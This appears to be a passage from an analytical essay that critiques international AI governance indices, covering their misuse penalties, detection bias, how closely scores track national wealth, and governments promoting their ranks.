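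Adams and colleagues lower a country's score if researchers found credible evidence that its government had used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights. The categories of use include mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, discriminatory public services, misuse in policing, and weapons. The adjustment multiplies the country's average over the five dimensions by 0.96 for evidence in one category, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more.

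The Netherlands scored 81.60, 80.51, 72.25, 83.67 and 68.14 on the five dimensions, and its average of 77.23 is the highest of all 135 countries. Its multiplier of 0.90 reduces that to a final score of 69.51, which puts it fifth. Dividing any country's final score by its average gives its multiplier.

| Country | Average of the five dimensions | Multiplier | Final score | Points lost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
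| Norway | 75.26 | None | 75.26 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 75.61 | 0.93 | 70.32 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 77.23 | 0.90 | 69.51 | 7.7 | 5 |
| Australia | 58.75 | 0.96 | 56.40 | 2.3 | 23 |
| Serbia | 50.18 | None | 50.17 | 0 | 33 |
| China | 48.42 | 0.90 | 43.58 | 4.8 | 42 |
| Myanmar | 12.20 | 0.96 | 11.71 | 0.5 | 126 |

A highly rated country loses more points than a poorly rated one for the same conduct, so an offence that lowers Australia's score by more than two points lowers Myanmar's by half a point. Each further category of misuse deducts fewer points than the one before, and categories after the fourth deduct none. Researchers could record only one instance per category, so a system that harmed tens of thousands of families counts the same as a small trial. The Netherlands and China receive the same penalty. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not reflect the scale or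 severity of misuse.

The penalties are also unlikely to refer to the best-known scandals, because Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the exposure of the student grant profile all came before the researchers' evidence period began in November 2023. Mass biometric surveillance, which accounts for more than half of the countries with a penalty, is a likelier reason for many of the penalties. Serbia's Social Card was in use throughout the period but brought no penalty. It may not have qualified, since nobody outside the ministry has seen its algorithm, which may follow simple rules.

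Detection bias is the more general problem. The 35 penalised countries include 27 of the 67 highest-ranked countries but only eight of the 68 below them. They include three of the 39 African countries but a third of the others. Richer governments probably use more AI, which must explain part of the difference, but misuse is also easier to document in open countries.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more transparent countries "may be victims of detection bias". They answer that the variety of countries on the list shows that researchers can find such evidence in many settings. The list does include Belarus, China, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, so misuse sometimes comes to light in closed countries, but this doesn't show that it comes to light there as often as in the Netherlands.

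The penalty is right in principle, because a government that misuses AI should not rank first for responsible AI. But a test of whether the index predicts government misuse should use the average of the five dimensions, which excludes the penalty. By that average, the Netherlands, which had two discriminatory profiling systems exposed within five years, would rank first in the world.

### Incidents inside the AGILE score

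The AGILE Index has a worse version of the same problem. A country's documented incidents very likely lower its governance environment score, so testing that score against incident counts would be circular. Documented incidents roughly doubled in 2024 in the counts that Zeng and colleagues use. A country could lose points because its newspapers reported more incidents, even if its government's conduct had not changed.

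Zeng and colleagues call their fourth pillar "governance effectiveness", which sounds like what the deepfake and false-debt cases tested. Under that heading, they report on public trust in AI and optimism about it, the share of women among AI researchers, open models and datasets, academic publications, and how well vulnerable groups can use digital services. None of these findings concerns enforcement or compensation. Trust and optimism tend to be higher in poorer countries, which helps explain why those countries score 46 on the pillar and rich ones score 43.

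Another pillar, AI development, measures research, infrastructure and industry. It has the widest gap between rich and poor countries, 48 against 24, so the total score partly reflects how much AI a country produces. The Chinese state funds the project through two research programmes, and China ranks first. This is one more reason not to rely on a single publisher, though it doesn't prove bias, since American and British organisations also produce ratings in which their own countries do well.

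### How much of a rank is wealth

Levy Yeyati writes that the link between national income and the ratings is mostly weak. The correlations he gives for this, however, concern only the innovation and research parts of the scores. His regressions on the full scores show a strong link. After adjusting for whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean, a doubling of income per head goes with these differences on a scale of 0 to 100:

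| Rating | Points gained per doubling of income | Variation explained by income and region |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI index | 5.6 | 36% |
| Oxford index | 4.9 | 39% |
| IMF index | 4.7 | 43% |
| AGILE Index | 2.2 | 33% |

The Responsible AI index rises most steeply with income, even though it was designed to represent poorer regions fairly. That result comes from the first edition, but the second still bases 30% of its score on background conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, which tend to be better in rich countries. Kosovo, for example, scores zero for AI policy but 18.59 points overall, and 18.28 of those points come from other organisations' data on its general conditions. It ranks just above Tajikistan, which does have some AI policy.

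Some of the link goes back to conditions that existed long before today's governments took office. *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank paper (Mandon, 2025), tests which of 67 historical, political and economic characteristics best predicted the IMF index of 2023. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the best predictors, as were a Confucian heritage and a location in East Asia. A history of coups and revolutions went with lower scores.

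Mandon suggests a way to see past this. He predicts each country's IMF score from its economic complexity, meaning the range and sophistication of its exports and research, and looks at what is left over:

overperformance = actual score − (α + β × economic complexity)

Here α and β are the values that best fit the whole sample, with larger countries given more weight. A country counts as an overperformer if the result is positive and its score is also above both the average and the median for its income group. Rwanda, Ghana and Viet Nam qualify among the poorer countries.

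A researcher could use the same leftover as a fairer predictor of responses, because it excludes much of what wealth explains. The countries on the list offer no obvious support for this approach. They include Australia and the Netherlands, which ignored warnings about their benefit systems for years, as well as Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok faster than any other country.

Mandon chose the IMF's index over Oxford's because an international institution faces more scrutiny than a private consultancy. The two indices have a correlation of 0.93, so the choice probably made little difference to the results.

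### Investing for the index

The clearest evidence that governments pursue ranks for their own sake is Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI, which Levy Yeyati cites. It sets the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI and the top ten in an index of open data. He says the United Arab Emirates created prominent AI ministries and hired foreign talent partly to rise in the rankings. In Latin America, he says, several governments published AI strategies in English so that index makers would notice them, even where they had almost no budget to carry them out. He calls that evidence anecdotal. Brazil and Chile, by contrast, worked on ethics and rights and gained little recognition, because the best-known rankings gave few points for it.

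Governments use good results for publicity. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated a rise to 40th on the Oxford index and a "record level of digitalization of government services" of 99.63%. That figure is an index score, not the share of services that are online. The corrected table gives Ukraine 80.24 for the whole Public Sector Adoption pillar and ranks it 41st overall.

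Egypt's communications ministry announced that Egypt had climbed 14 places, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026). Egypt's score had risen only from 55.6 to 57.5, and Oxford Insights had calculated the two figures by different methods. The ministry also said Egypt had come third in the Arab world, but it is fourth in the corrected table, behind Bahrain. Cambodia's telecommunications ministry called a rise from 145th to 118th "remarkable progress", according to AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026).

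Publicity alone does not show that a government shaped its policy to suit an index, because ministries advertise good results whether or not they were aiming for them. Saudi Arabia has also gone beyond publishing a strategy by putting its sovereign wealth fund behind a national AI company. Oxford Insights made a better test possible in 2025, when it began to reward new things, such as plans for managing AI's effects on society and security. If governments work towards the index, they should publish more documents on those subjects before the next editions, especially in countries that advertise their ranks. If budgets and staff do not follow, the new points will be a worse measure of capacity than the old ones were.

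The publishers slightly increase this temptation. Iida and colleagues invite governments to submit evidence of their work for the 2026 edition, which favours governments with staff to spare for compiling it. Oxford Insights is also a consultancy, and its chief executive writes in the same report that it has supported many governments with their AI plans, so some of the governments it ranks are probably its clients. Nothing suggests that it has adjusted a client's score, but the report does not list its clients, so readers cannot check. Adams and colleagues gave governments no say in whether their country was included, and used their own researchers in each country to collect the evidence.

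### What the publishers claim

None of the publishers claims to predict how a country will handle an incident. Adams and colleagues say that their index measures "publicly verifiable governance conditions" and leaves out much of what goes on in a country. Iida and colleagues describe their framework as a set of things governments should consider to be ready for AI. The OECD says its new index measures capabilities and tracks how far countries carry out its recommendation on AI. On this defence, showing that highly rated countries respond badly to incidents would test the ratings for something they were not designed to do.

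That answers the charge of false advertising better than the practical problem. Adams and colleagues also say that the index assesses whether governments are governing AI in ways that protect rights, and that protection either works or fails when someone is wrongly told they owe a debt or finds a faked nude picture of themselves. If the conditions the index measures make no difference in such cases, it is unclear why anyone should want to improve them. The conditions could matter and still be too far removed from any one incident for a handful of cases to show it. That is a fair reply, but only a larger test could support it.

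The publishers are more convincing when they argue that a common measure exposes gaps. Until researchers used the same questions to assess evidence from 135 countries, nobody could have said that a binding law backs 58% of the frameworks in developed countries but 22% in developing ones. A campaigner in a country without a disclosure rule can now point to Colombia, where a 2025 directive requires public bodies to publish each system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it.

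This benefit comes almost entirely from the answers to individual questions rather than from the ranks. Adams and colleagues seem to agree. They explain that they wrote most of their report in plain counts of countries because turning evidence into scores involves choices that may not be clear to readers. A minister learns more from "Only 55 countries have a framework on children's rights" than from an average score of 28.

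Levy Yeyati would keep a common baseline and let countries add indicators that match their own priorities, with Latin America as the testing ground. His March 2026 version turns those added indicators into a scorecard for the region. He concedes that countries become harder to compare as measures get closer to local conditions. For governments that care most about fairness, he recommends tracking whether authorities enforce people's rights rather than whether a law exists. Such indicators would come much closer to measuring what separated Australia's response from Serbia's, but they would depend on governments publishing their enforcement records.
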